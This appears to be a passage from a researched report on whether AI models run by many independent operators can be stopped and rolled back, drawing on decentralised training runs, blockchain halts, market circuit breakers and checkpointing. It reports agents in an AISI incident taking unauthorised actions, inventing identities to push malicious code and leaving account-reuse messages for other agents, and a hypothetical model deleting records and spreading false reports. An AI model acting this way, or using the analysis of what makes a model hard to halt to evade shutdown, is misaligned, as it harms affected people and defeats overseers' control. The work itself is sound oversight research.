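In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone leaked the weights through BitTorrent, a system in which users download pieces of a file from one another. Meta sent takedown requests to websites, but no central server held the BitTorrent copies, and people kept downloading and modifying the models.

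In August 2024 the company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator it had helped to develop, from its page on Hugging Face. Researchers at Stanford had reported the previous December that the dataset behind the model contained links to child sexual abuse images. Runway did not publicly explain the removal. Programs that fetched the model from Runway's page stopped working until someone gave them a new address. Other users uploaded their own copies to Hugging Face, and copies already on people's computers kept working.

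Larger models are somewhat harder to share. The 4-bit version of K3.1 Pro is more than ten times the size of the biggest LLaMA model, which took up about 130 GB at 16 bits. The size may discourage casual users, but it probably wouldn't discourage a company that can afford the server to run the model.

### Software updates and licences

An operator also needs software to run the model, and developers often publish that too. 吕 (2026), in *Kimi K3部署能力突破英伟达生态，完成45纳米推理芯片原型设计*, reports that Moonshot released three sets of supporting software with K3, including one that helps many processors share the work of running a very large model. 吕 also concludes from the hardware in Moonshot's tests that K3 can run on other companies' processors as well as Nvidia's.

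If the suppliers stopped updating this software, hosts would miss security fixes and support for newer hardware, but the installed versions would keep running. A supplier could also send out an update that disables the model. This would work only on operators who install updates automatically or don't notice in time what the update does. It would also give everyone else a reason to refuse later updates, including one that fixes the fault.

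A licence creates a weaker, legal dependence. Anyone may use, modify and redistribute K3.1 Pro, but a company that sells access to it and takes in more than $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Moonshot could presumably refuse to sign, and large companies would take the risk of a lawsuit seriously. But the thousand small hosts described earlier each earn $2 million a year, so none would need the agreement.

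### Credentials for outside services

A service can revoke an agent's credentials without knowing where the agent's model is running. A bank, for example, can protect its own customers this way without waiting for anyone else to agree.

An agent whose credentials have been revoked can still write code and change files on machines it already controls. Revoking a faulty model's credentials immediately protects records that an office keeps with an online storage company, but not records on the same machine as the model, because the model needs no outside credentials to reach them. An agent might also open new accounts, so services would have to recognise it when it came back. Thousands of services issue credentials, and nobody can revoke all of them at once.

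### Network access

An internet provider can cut off a host's remote users but not its local ones. A swarm is more vulnerable because it stops as soon as its machines lose contact with one another.

The provider first has to find the participants. Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for patterns of data transfer typical of training, though he thinks skilled operators might hide them. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of the traffic. It describes a model that contributors were paid to train over the internet. Each participant trained for 20 minutes, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging compressed changes, at no more than 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. A participant could therefore receive at most 4.4 GB and send about 1 GB in each round, or roughly 300 GB and 65 GB a day. That would be conspicuous on a home connection,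 but much less so at a company that rents out servers.

### What swarms could do by late 2026

Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates machines at several sites, from decentralised training, in which a community supplies the machines and nobody coordinates them centrally. Writers often confuse the two, and Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), for example, uses "decentralized" for both. The difference is crucial for a halt because a single order can stop a company, however many sites it uses.

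Google used its distributed training method, Decoupled DiLoCo, to train a model across four regions of the United States (Douillard, 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo*). Each group of chips, called a learner, trains its own copy of the model, and a central synchroniser merges the copies without waiting for learners that have failed. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) reports that, in simulations with 2.4 million chips, at least part of the system was training 99 percent of the time when the chips were split into 16 learners, compared with 42 percent when they formed one group. An outsider who closed one site would therefore do little to stop the training, but Google could still stop all of it.

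Strangers have trained models together too, on a smaller scale. The *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (2024) describes the first model with ten billion weights to be trained on computers around the world, which companies and individuals lent to the startup Prime Intellect. Covenant AI later let anyone with suitable hardware join its training run. Pluralis Research then tested Long's protocol learning in public with Pluralis-8B, as Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) describe in *Agora*.

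| Training run | Weights | Machines | Connections | What stayed central |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | Up to 14 approved groups of GPUs, 112 H100s in all | Ordinary internet | Approval of participants |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | At least 70 participants in total and 17 at a time on average, each with eight or more B200 GPUs | Up to 500 megabits per second down and 110 up | A validator that chose contributions, Cloudflare storage and the Bittensor blockchain |
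| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 330 contributed machines, mostly with consumer GPUs, plus some of Pluralis's own | Ordinary internet | Admission, averaging and checkpoints |
| Decoupled DiLoCo (2026) | 12 billion | Google's chips in four US regions | 2 to 5 gigabits per second | Google's ownership and the synchroniser |

These community runs were far smaller than those of the leading developers. If each participant in Covenant-72B brought the minimum of eight GPUs, about 135 GPUs were in use on average, while training a leading model may take 100,000. Covenant-72B scored about as well as LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta had released in 2023. The company 0G Labs (2026) says it trained a larger model, with 107 billion weights, over 1-gigabit connections in July 2025. It says it used technology developed with China Mobile. It began training the model again in public in March 2026 and promised to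 publish the weights.

Other open projects have grown by relying on large clusters or on other developers' work. Prime Intellect says it built *INTELLECT-3*, which has 106 billion weights, by taking a model that another developer had published and training it further on 512 H200 GPUs. The Marin project began training a model of 535 billion weights in September 2026, and anyone can follow its progress. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) reports that a single foundation donated the computing power.

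By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each weight in use, per token (a short piece of text). Marin's model uses 23 billion weights at a time and is due to be trained on 18 trillion tokens, which comes to about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations. Covenant-72B, with 72 billion weights and 1.1 trillion tokens, took about a fifth of that.

Later stages of training may be easier to share among strangers because their machines can work more independently. For *INTELLECT-2* (2025), an open network of contributors further trained a model of 32 billion weights through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Kryś and colleagues cite later tests in which the resulting model seemed to do worse than the original, though the decentralised method may not have been the cause.

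### What an outsider could still cut in a swarm

Pluralis could have ended the Pluralis-8B run at any time. Its gatekeeper software gave each approved machine a short-lived credential, and the other machines refused to connect to any machine without one. Pluralis could therefore expel a machine by not renewing its credential, much as a signer could stop a licensed chip. Only Pluralis's own machines averaged the copies of each part of the model, and new contributors started from checkpoints that Pluralis had saved. The run continued while contributed machines joined 669 times and left 607 times in 40 days, but it would probably have failed soon after Pluralis switched off these services.

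Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run "was not decentralized", but their general goal is a version that needs no central organiser. Each contributor held only one of the model's seven parts, so none could have left with the whole model. Pluralis probably could have assembled it, because its machines handled every part. A court order to Pluralis would therefore have been enough to stop the training, and perhaps to recover the model for inspection.

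Covenant-72B also relied on a few central services. Participants uploaded their changes to Cloudflare's storage, a validator chose which ones to use, and the Bittensor blockchain coordinated the work. Losing any of these would have interrupted the training. But the model would not have been lost, because every participant held a full copy and Covenant AI published checkpoints during training. Participants could also have moved to another storage company.

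Running a finished model across strangers' machines is at an earlier stage. In *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, Toth and Oprisa (2026) connected three hosts over public networks and tested inference at the size of a model with 75.8 billion weights. The test measured how large a model the hosts could serve together, and the models that Toth and Oprisa trained were far smaller. In their shared training run, a coordinator combined updates from six GPUs, all on one physical machine. In simulations of unreliable networks, quality fell sharply when fewer than about 60 percent of the updates arrived on time.

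For now, most known swarms have an organiser that a government could approach. This gives a government only limited control, because operators who want to run a dangerous model don't need a swarm. They can run their own copy of even the best open-weight model on one server.

### What to measure

The clearest evidence would be the share of a model's total output that comes from its largest hosts. If ten hosts produced 95 percent of Kimi K3.1 Pro's output, ten orders could end nearly all of its use, but governments would need a different plan if those hosts produced only 40 percent. Cloud companies and the services that pass requests to different hosts each have part of this information and could publish totals without naming customers.

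Researchers would also have to count the small clusters, because a small percentage of the world's chips can still be a large number. If the world had 20 million AI processors and only 1 percent were outside large data centres, those 200,000 processors would be enough for 25,000 servers with eight each. Barnett similarly warns that enough untracked chips could defeat his plan even if most chips were easy to find.

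Operators could measure how quickly they replace what they lose. In a drill, a cloud company would close the accounts of hosts that had agreed to take part and record how long they took to reappear elsewhere. A swarm's organiser could switch off its gatekeeper or storage during a test run, time how long the machines kept working, and see whether the participants could restart without the missing part. Google's simulations covered random chip failures, which differ from a deliberate attempt to stop the system.

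Finally, safety testers could find out how much hardware a dangerous use requires by giving a model the same harmful task in a sealed environment on one server, then ten, then a hundred. Closing the large data centres to the model would make the task much harder to carry out if it takes a hundred servers, but would do little to prevent it if one is enough.

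## Whether independent operators can stop together in time

If no outsider can cut off an AI system run by many operators, the operators have to stop it themselves. How long this takes depends on each operator's controls and on how many operators have to act before the whole system stops.

### How one operator stops an agent

In August 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice for organisations that run AI agents, after several incidents in which agents did things nobody had authorised. *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* (Turner) quotes its advice that operators should always be able to "pull the plug". Ending the agent's program may not be enough. The NCSC also wants operators to be able to restrict the agent's network access quickly and to cut the link between the agent and its model, which often runs on another company's servers.

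Servers often restart a program automatically when it ends, so the operator also has to turn off automatic restarts. The agent may also have started other programs and given them its passwords. Revoking the agent's credentials locks those programs out of its accounts too. The NCSC recommends short-lived credentials where possible, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Short-lived credentials expire even if the operator forgets to revoke them.

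Somebody also needs the authority to stop the system. In May the NCSC told organisations to work out before deployment who can stop an agent, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. That is harder when the agent is part of software bought from another company, and the agent will keep running if the vendor and the customer each expect the other to stop it. IT Brew asked whether the vendor or the customer's head of IT should do so.

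The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) stopped its agents within an hour of receiving a security alert on 28 July 2026, but AISI's *Incident Report* dates their first unauthorised actions to 25 July. The alert came from AISI's general security monitoring, because nobody had set up monitoring for the test itself. By then one agent had invented several identities to try to get malicious code into a public software project. An agent had also left public messages explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Ending the runs did not remove any of this, so AISI had to clean it up with help from GitHub, where the agents had left it. If a different operator's agents had found those messages first, AISI could not have stopped those agents.

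### How many operators have to stop

Suppose every operator of a model is asked to stop, and each has a 99 percent chance of complying. If each operator has a full copy, the model stops completely only if all of them comply. With 100 operators, the chance of this is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. With 1,000 operators, it is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004 percent, and on average ten operators keep running the model. For an even chance of stopping all 1,000 copies, each operator's chance of refusing or missing the request could be no more than about 1 in 1,400.

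A blockchain with a two-thirds quorum is much easier to halt, because any 34 of 100 equal validators can stall it. Even if each validator is only 50 percent likely to comply, the chance that at least 34 do so is over 99.9 percent.

Stopping a swarm can require more than one operator to leave, but not all of them. Suppose a model is split into 32 stages, with ten machines holding each stage and a different operator for each of the 320 machines. The swarm stops once any stage has lost all ten of its machines. If each machine leaves independently with a probability of 0.5, the chance that a particular stage loses all ten is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. The chance that all 32 stages survive and the swarm keeps running is (1 − 0.5¹⁰)³², or about 97 percent. If the probability of each machine leaving is 0.8, the chance that the swarm keeps running is about 3 percent.

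The table compares the chance of a complete halt for three levels of compliance.

| Design | Who has to stop | Each complies with probability 0.5 | Probability 0.8 | Probability 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 full copies | All 100 operators | Practically zero | Practically zero | 37 percent |
| 1,000 full copies | All 1,000 operators | Practically zero | Practically zero | 0.004 percent |
| Blockchain with 100 equal validators | Any 34 validators | Over 99.9 percent | Practically certain | Practically certain |
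| Swarm with 32 stages of ten machines | All ten holders of any one stage | 3 percent | 97 percent | Practically certain |

Operators who knew which machines held which stage could stop the swarm by withdrawing far fewer machines. Withdrawing ten, about 3 percent of the total, would be enough if all ten held the same stage.

The ten would still have to leave at nearly the same time, which is Long's condition. If they left one by one over a week, newcomers could copy the stage from a machine that still had it, but if they all left in the same minute, the others could restore it only from a checkpoint.

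### Operators influence one another

These figures assume that operators decide independently. In practice their decisions are linked, because they read the same news, obey the same governments and rent from the same cloud providers. Suppose 100 hosts all follow the advice of one security company, which recommends stopping in 99 emergencies out of 100. Each host still has a 99 percent chance of stopping, but the chance that all of them stop rises from 37 percent to 99 percent.

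Shared influences can also keep operators running. If one government orders the ten hosts in its country to ignore the request, a complete halt is impossible, however reliable the other 90 are. Whether a swarm stops also depends on where its machines are. If all ten holders of a stage rent from the same data centre, closing it stops the swarm, but closing ten other data centres might not.

Shared software can stop operators together even when none of them wants to stop. At 09:53 UTC on 6 February 2024, a bug trapped the validators of the Solana blockchain in an endless loop. More than 95 percent of the voting power was running the same version of the software, so nearly every validator got stuck on the same batch of entries. According to Anza's *02-06-24 Solana Mainnet Beta Outage Report* (2024), engineers published a corrected version and restart instructions at about 12:34, and the blockchain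 was running again at 14:55.

Solana had seven such outages in its first five years, according to Helius' *A Complete History of Solana Outages*. Its designers preferred a halt to the risk of two conflicting records. A validator's stake, the cryptocurrency committed to it, determines its voting power. Restarting takes more agreement than stopping, because validators with at least 80 percent of the stake have to return first. Validators with just over a third of the stake can stop Solana, and those with just over a fifth can keep it stopped. Waiting for enough validators to come back took up most of a six-hour outage in December 2020.

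Ethereum's designers made the opposite choice. On 11 and 12 May 2023, outdated messages overloaded several of the programs that Ethereum validators use, including one called Prysm. Offchain Labs' *Mainnet postmortems* reports that only 30.7 percent of the voting power was taking part at the worst point. Ethereum could not finalise new entries for nine 6.4-minute epochs, or about an hour, but the remaining validators kept adding batches at less than half the usual rate, and users noticed little. Another program, Lighthouse, had discarded the outdated messages and stayed online. Ethereum recovered without anyone intervening.

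Ethereum can also recover when many validators leave. After more than four epochs without finality, it begins to take away the stake of absent validators, a penalty that EtherWorld describes as a safeguard to restore finality. Suppose validators with 40 percent of the stake leave in protest. The other 60 percent is less than the two thirds needed to finalise entries. But once the absent validators have lost a quarter of their stake, the remaining validators hold 60 parts out of 90 and can finalise entries again. A third of the validators could therefore delay Ethereum but not stop it for good. An AI swarm that replaces every machine it loses would be just as hard for a minority to halt.

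### Deliberate halts

The operators of BNB Chain, a blockchain associated with the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, stopped it on 6 October 2022. An attacker had exploited a bridge, a program that moves currency between blockchains, to issue 2 million units of the currency BNB, worth about $566 million. The first million appeared at 18:26 UTC and the second at 20:43, according to Nansen's *BNB Chain’s Cross-Chain Bridge Exploit Explained*. About three hours after the hack, BNB Chain announced that it would halt.

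Binance's chief executive, Changpeng Zhao, wrote that "we have asked all validators" to suspend the blockchain (Fortune, 2022). BNB Chain (2022) explained that staff had to contact the validators "one by one". The chain had 44 validators in different time zones, 26 of them active, and this delayed the halt.

By then the attacker had sent $127 million to other blockchains, according to a security firm cited in The Block's *BNB Chain resumes service after hacker siphons at least $100 million*, or $137 million by Nansen's count. The halt trapped most of the rest. A halt within two hours would have prevented the second half of the theft. But the attacker began borrowing other currencies against the stolen BNB four minutes after the first theft, and had borrowed over $110 million within about six minutes. People phoning one another could not have reacted in time to prevent the borrowing, though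 a faster halt might have trapped more of the money.

Bittensor stopped much faster because the Opentensor Foundation did not have to ask anyone. At 19:06 UTC on 2 July 2024, an attacker began emptying users' accounts with private keys stolen through a fake software package. The foundation noticed unusual transfers at 19:26 and had put the validators behind a firewall by 19:41, according to The Block's *Bittensor identifies vulnerability behind $8 million exploit in post-mortem* (2024). This "safe mode" stopped all transactions.

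The halt may have been slower than the foundation's account suggests. Rekt's *Bittensor* describes thefts over three hours. The Block cited a public record of the blockchain in which the last transaction was about 35 hours old on the morning of 4 July, which would put the halt some hours later. The attacker took about $8 million in either case. Manifold's *Bittensor PyPi Hack* (2024) describes how a separate team trapped some of the money and blocked the attacker from a bridge to another blockchain.

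In May 2025, validators of the Sui blockchain stopped only the attacker's accounts after an attacker took about $223 million from Cetus, an exchange that runs on Sui. The theft began at 10:30 UTC on 22 May and Cetus's monitoring detected it at 10:40, according to a timeline from ITC.ua. Cetus had disabled its own programs by 11:20, and at 12:50 validators began voting to refuse transactions from the attacker's addresses.

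Sui's validators could freeze the stolen funds because each validator's software already had a deny list, to which its operator can add an address. Wublock's *How Did Sui Freeze $160M from a Hacker?* argues that without this feature, calling all 113 validators individually would have taken too long. A freeze only needs validators with more than a third of the stake, and 19 of them held that much, according to Chainflow, which runs a Sui validator. The freeze caught about $162 million. The attacker had already converted the rest of the stolen funds into Ethereum's currency, according to Blockworks' *Sui shares details on $220M Cetus exploit, vows to step up security*.

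Who led the freeze is disputed. Chainflow says the Sui Foundation, Cetus and the security firm OtterSec coordinated it. In Blockworks' *$160M in stolen funds puts Sui’s decentralization to the test*, a foundation representative denied that it could block addresses or control validators. That is formally correct, since each validator edits its own list. But Chainflow, which supported the freeze, warned that many validators depend on the foundation for a significant part of their stake, which could create conflicts of interest. Such a validator may find it hard to refuse the foundation's requests.

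The table separates the time each group took to notice the problem from the time it took to act.

| Halt | Start to detection | Detection to halt | Who called for it | Who had to act | What escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BNB Chain, 2022 | Within about three hours, including the halt | Not separately known | Binance's chief executive and BNB Chain's staff | Validators contacted one by one | $127–137 million of $566 million |
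| Bittensor, 2024 | 20 minutes, by the foundation's account | 15 minutes | Opentensor Foundation | The foundation alone | About $8 million, some of it later trapped |
| Sui, 2025 | 10 minutes | 2 hours 10 minutes until validators began to act | Sui Foundation, Cetus and OtterSec | Validators with over a third of the stake | About $60 million of $223 million |
| AISI's agents, 2026 | Up to three days | Within an hour | AISI's own staff | AISI alone | Messages, accounts and code on public sites |

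None of these groups had time for a proper debate. Sui's validators voted formally on what to do with the frozen money, but the vote opened five days after the theft and had to run for at least two days, according to the Sui Foundation's *Response to the Cetus Incident* (2025). Chainflow thought even 48 hours was too short for validators to consult the people whose stake they held. It had still joined the freeze promptly, because a freeze left time to decide about the money. Operators of an AI system might similarly agree to a short pause more readily than to a permanent shutdown.

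### How quickly operators follow an instruction

Emergency repairs give some idea of how fast a larger group can act. On 5 August 2024 an outside researcher warned Solana's engineers about a fault that could have let an attacker halt the blockchain. Solana had about 1,500 machines producing batches, run by almost as many people. Two days later, Solana Foundation staff began messaging these operators privately, because a public announcement would have shown attackers where to look.

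Each message contained a digital fingerprint that identified the incident and its date. Well-known engineers posted the same fingerprint on their public accounts so validators could check that the message was real. The instructions followed at 14:00 UTC on 8 August, and by 20:00 validators with more than two thirds of the stake had installed the repair. Six hours is fast for so many independent operators, but they had known since the day before that instructions were coming.

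The validators who used Prysm had no warning when it failed again on 4 December 2025. The share of Ethereum's voting power taking part fell to about 75 percent. At 04:34 UTC, Offchain Labs, which develops Prysm, announced a fix that required only changing a setting. Participation was above 80 percent within about ten minutes, above 90 percent by 06:00 and above 95 percent by 07:12. So more than two and a half hours after the announcement, as much as a fifth of the affected voting power may not have responded, although some validators were probably offline for other reasons.

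These operators lost income for as long as the fault lasted, so they had good reason to act quickly. If the thousand hosts of the faulty office model responded at the same rate, up to 200 would still be running it after two and a half hours. The real number would probably be higher, because the hosts would lose income by stopping.

### Thresholds agreed beforehand

Stock exchanges avoid most of this delay by deciding in advance when to stop. The United States has more than a dozen stock exchanges, many of them competitors, and they all follow the same market-wide circuit breakers. If the S&P 500, an index of large companies' share prices, falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, every exchange stops trading for 15 minutes. A fall of 13 percent triggers another 15-minute halt. Neither halt applies after 3:25 p.m., shortly before the market closes, but a fall of 20 percent ends trading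 for the day at any hour. In March 2020, the 7 percent rule halted trading on four days.

A rule sets when all exchanges must halt trading in a crash, so no exchange has to decide whether a particular crash is serious enough. None loses customers by stopping, because its rivals stop too. Regulators can punish an exchange that ignores the rule. The halt also ends at a set time, so each exchange gives up little by agreeing to it.

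AI operators could adopt a similar rule, as Gruetzemacher suggested for fast-moving accidents, but it would be difficult to find something to measure. Exchanges can all see the same undisputed index, but no comparable number exists for the harm an AI model is doing, and many harms come to light only days later. Hosts of the office model might agree to pause it for 24 hours if two of three named laboratories reproduced the deletion of records. This would work for a fault that anyone can test, but not for a series of cyberattacks that may or may not involve the model.

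Someone who faked the evidence or bribed two laboratories could also use a rule of this kind to take a competitor's model offline for a day. Short pauses limit that damage, and requiring the laboratories to publish their tests would make a false alarm easier to expose.

### Whether AI operators could do the same

One organisation was enough to halt Bittensor, and 19 validators were enough to freeze the Sui attacker's accounts. If only a few large companies run a model, they could stop it about as quickly. If a thousand small hosts run it, just contacting them all at five minutes a call would take one person 83 hours, or 20 people just over four. These estimates assume that somebody has a list of the hosts, which nobody has for a downloaded model.

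Solana's operators share a public chat channel, and most have alarms that go off when the blockchain stops. Hosts of an open-weight model have neither, and the model may appear to work normally on their machines while it destroys a customer's records. Developers could set up a mailing list for security warnings and invite hosts to join when they download the weights. Careful hosts would probably join, and some of the others might if customers began to ask about it.

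People harmed by an agent also need a way to reach its operator. The NCSC encourages operators to make their agents' activity easy to trace, for instance by adding identifying information to outgoing messages. A company under attack from a faulty agent could then contact the operator directly. This helps with accidents, but a malicious operator will leave the information out.

Any warning system would need a way to prove that a message is genuine, as Solana's fingerprints did. Otherwise an attacker could shut down thousands of services with one convincing email. Developers could sign their warnings digitally. They could also build something like Sui's deny list into the serving software, so that hosts who opted in would automatically pause any model version on a signed list. That could cut the delay for those hosts from hours to minutes. But hosts who turned the feature off wouldn't pause,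 and anyone who stole the signing key could pause all the hosts who had it on.

The blockchain operators also had money at stake. A large theft can lower the value of a currency that all validators hold, so most of them gain from stopping it. The Sui freeze cost validators little, because they kept earning fees from everyone except the attacker. AI hosts may not share the harm their model causes. When an office loses its records, the host that served it may lose a customer, but the other hosts lose nothing and can pick up business from any host that stops. Hosts would be more willing to block one dangerous kind of request than to stop the model entirely, since they could keep selling everything else.

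Hosts might stop sooner if the harm affected them too, for instance if they faced lawsuits or if insurers refused to cover a model after a warning. Cloud companies could also put pressure on hosts by threatening to close their accounts. These pressures work more slowly than a validator's loss of income, which starts within minutes, and they do not affect someone running the model at home.

Even if AI hosts had good communication channels and a common interest in stopping, a copied model would be harder to halt than a blockchain, because hosts that refuse to stop can keep running it without the others. The designers of a swarm could prevent this by requiring a two-thirds quorum to keep the model running and, as on Solana, 80 percent to restart it. But anyone who controlled just over a third of the machines could then shut down a harmless model, which is the kind of power that supporters of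 protocol learning want to avoid.

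## Whether the system can be returned to an earlier state

Operators who have stopped a faulty system will usually want to restart it from a point before the fault. To do that, they need a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of everything the system needs to continue. This is simple with one machine. A program that adds up a shop's sales can pause after every thousand receipts and save the running total and the number of the last receipt counted, which it needs to resume in the right place. If the machine fails at receipt 7,400, the program loads the copy from receipt 7,000 and counts the next 400 receipts again. When the system runs on many machines, their copies must also be consistent with one another.

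### Copies taken at different moments

Suppose machines A and B hold customers' credits, 100 on A and 50 on B. A saves its state and then sends 30 credits to B. B saves its state a minute later, when it holds 80. Restoring both copies gives 180 credits, although only 150 ever existed. If B instead saves before the credits arrive and A saves after sending them, the copies add up to 120, which is 30 too few. Each copy is accurate, but one was saved before the transfer and the other after it. Telling both machines to save at noon doesn't fully solve this, because their clocks never agree exactly.

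*Distributed Snapshots* (Chandy and Lamport, 1985) showed how machines can make a consistent set of copies of their states without a shared clock and without stopping work. One machine saves its state and sends a special message, called a marker, to each machine it is connected to. A machine that receives its first marker saves its own state and sends markers in turn. It then records any messages that arrive on each of its other connections until a marker arrives on that connection. Those messages were in transit, so they belong in the snapshot.

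With 100 credits on A and 50 on B, a snapshot might go like this:

1. A saves its balance of 100 and sends B a marker.
2. A sends B 10 credits, which leaves 90.
3. Before the marker arrives, B sends A 20 credits, which leaves 30.
4. B receives the marker. It saves its balance of 30, records that nothing was in transit from A, and sends A a marker.
5. B receives the 10 credits. They came after the marker, so they stay out of the snapshot.
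6. A receives the 20 credits. B's marker hasn't arrived yet, so A adds them to the snapshot as a message in transit.
7. A receives B's marker, and the snapshot is complete.

The snapshot contains 100 credits on A, 30 on B and 20 in transit, for a total of 150. The machines were never in this state, because A had already sent its 10 credits when B sent its 20. They would have been in it if B had sent first. Chandy and Lamport proved that the system could always have passed through the recorded state between the start and end of the snapshot, so it is safe to restart from that state.

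Google's Decoupled DiLoCo uses a version of this method to take snapshots of AI training runs. The central synchroniser saves its state, and the next message it sends to each group of chips serves as the marker. According to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, the synchroniser leaves out any group that has failed so that it cannot delay the snapshot. Google owns all of these machines. Chandy and Lamport assumed that every machine follows the rules and that messages arrive in the order they were sent, but an operator could deliberately spoil a shared snapshot by saving a false state, and the other operators could not detect this from the markers.

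### The domino effect

Machines that save their state without coordinating can lose far more work than their operators expect. Suppose A saves at 1:00, 3:00 and 5:00, B saves at 2:00 and 4:00, and each sends the other a message half an hour after each save. B fails at 5:15 and returns to 4:00. That cancels the message B sent at 4:30, but A's 5:00 copy records its arrival, so A has to return to 3:00. This cancels A's 3:30 message, which is in B's 4:00 copy, so B has to return to 2:00. The same problem then sends A back to 1:00 and B to the very beginning, leaving A's 1:00 copy as the only usable one of the five.

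*A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) describes this domino effect and several ways to prevent it. Machines can coordinate their snapshots. They can also take snapshots independently but attach information about recent ones to each message. The receiving machine uses this to decide whether to take an extra snapshot, so that there is always a set of snapshots that fit together. A third method is to log the messages each machine receives and replay them after a failure. Labelling each message with its sender and the sender's latest snapshot lets the machines work out afterwards which snapshots fit together, but it does not prevent the domino effect.

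A population of AI agents is exposed to the domino effect because users save their agents' states at different times, if at all. In the faulty office model example, some agents passed on the false message that a company's records were in order. Restoring one of those agents to the previous day does not remove the message from the agents that received it. Their users would have to restore them too, and so would the users of any agents that heard from them. If each message carried a label, users could find and correct the affected memories without restoring everything else. This would work only if agents from different companies used the same labels and kept them when they summarised or forwarded a message.

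Returning a system to an earlier state does not reverse its effects on the outside world. Elnozahy and colleagues note that a printer cannot unprint a character and a cash machine cannot recover the money it has paid out. If a cash machine pays a customer $100, fails, and restarts from a copy made before the withdrawal, the customer has both the money and the old balance. The system therefore has to save the withdrawal before it releases the cash, which computer scientists call the output commit problem. Solving it keeps the bank's records correct after a crash, but does not recover money paid to the wrong person.

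### What a training checkpoint holds

The weights are only part of what a developer needs to resume training. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) lists the contents of a checkpoint for a model with 166.7 billion weights. For each weight, the checkpoint holds three four-byte numbers: the weight itself, a running average of recent corrections to it, and a running average of the squares of those corrections. The training program uses the two averages to calculate how far to move the weight next. At 12 bytes per weight, the checkpoint takes up about 2 terabytes. It also holds small items such as the program's place in the training data and the state of its random-number generator.

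Running a model requires much less data than resuming its training. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) reports a checkpoint of 923 gigabytes for resuming training and weights of about 225 gigabytes for serving the model. Developers who publish a model usually publish only the weights. A host that kept last month's weights can go back to last month's model within minutes. But if the fault entered during training, somebody has to resume training from a checkpoint saved before the fault, and probably only the developer has one.

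Restoring a running agent requires a different kind of checkpoint. *SecondChance* (2026), which tests how well agents recover from mistakes, saves the state of the agent's environment (such as files and databases), the history of what the agent has seen, and its task and tool settings. The test software checks the restored environment against recorded values before letting the agent act. Replaying an agent's recorded actions can still produce a different result, for instance when a command depends on the network.

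### How often to save

Frequent saving wastes time on saving, and infrequent saving wastes work after a failure. In 1974, John Young, an engineer at Martin Marietta, worked out the best compromise. Let *S* be the time one save takes, *M* the average time between failures and *T* the interval between saves. Saving takes up a share *S/T* of the time. A failure comes on average halfway through an interval and destroys *T/2* of work, so repeated work takes up a share *T/2M*. The sum is smallest when the two shares are equal:

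*T* = √(2 × *S* × *M*)

Meta's training of Llama 3 on up to 16,384 chips stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) assumes that a save takes five minutes on two other large clusters. With those two figures, the interval between saves that loses the least time is √(2 × 5 × 180), or about 42 minutes. Saving and repeating lost work would then each take up about 12 percent of the time, or about 24 percent in total. Saving either every 10 minutes or every three hours would raise that total to about 53 percent.

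The computer in Young's *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* failed about every 15 hours and took 15 seconds to save, which gave an interval of 21 minutes. The table compares it with two recent training runs:

| System | Time to save | Time between failures | Best interval | Interval used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young's IBM computer (1974) | 15 seconds | 14.7 hours | 21 minutes | Not given |
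| Solar Open, main training phase (2025) | 18 seconds | 56 hours | 45 minutes | 134 minutes |
| Ling-1T (2025) | Not given | Not given | Not given | 48 minutes |

The Solar Open figures come from Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), about a Korean training run on 480 of a cluster's 504 chips. Saving checkpoints a third as often as the rule recommends raised the total time lost only from about 1.3 percent to 2.2 percent. Each restart also took about half an hour, because the machines had to load the checkpoint and the data. For Ling-1T, a model with a trillion weights, *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) derives the same rule from the number of failures per day.

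A similar rule applies to agents. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) addresses how often to check an agent's work when a failed check means repeating every step since the previous check. If a check takes as much work as four steps and the agent makes a mistake about once in 100 steps, the best interval is √(4 × 100), or 20 steps. The formula lacks Young's factor of two because the agent repeats the whole interval rather than, on average, half of it.

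Young assumed that somebody notices a failure at once, which is reasonable for a dead chip but not for a model that quietly deletes records. When people take weeks to notice a fault, they need old checkpoints more than frequent ones. A developer who saved the 2-terabyte checkpoint every 42 minutes and kept every copy for a month would need about 2,000 terabytes of storage. Keeping one copy an hour for the last day and one a day for the last month would take about 108 terabytes and still let the developer go back 30 days.

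### Finding the last good checkpoint

A fault can recur if the system isn't rolled back far enough. The developers of K2-Horizon, a family of open models, monitored the model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, and usually restarted from the latest checkpoint when it jumped. Near step 199,555, the loss rose from about 0.9 to about 18. They restarted from step 199,500, but the same jump recurred until they went back to step 196,000. A little later, their monitoring software restarted the run from step 200,500 more than 40 times before a restart from step 200,000 succeeded. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports 40 of these deeper rollbacks in the project, the longest being 4,217 steps.

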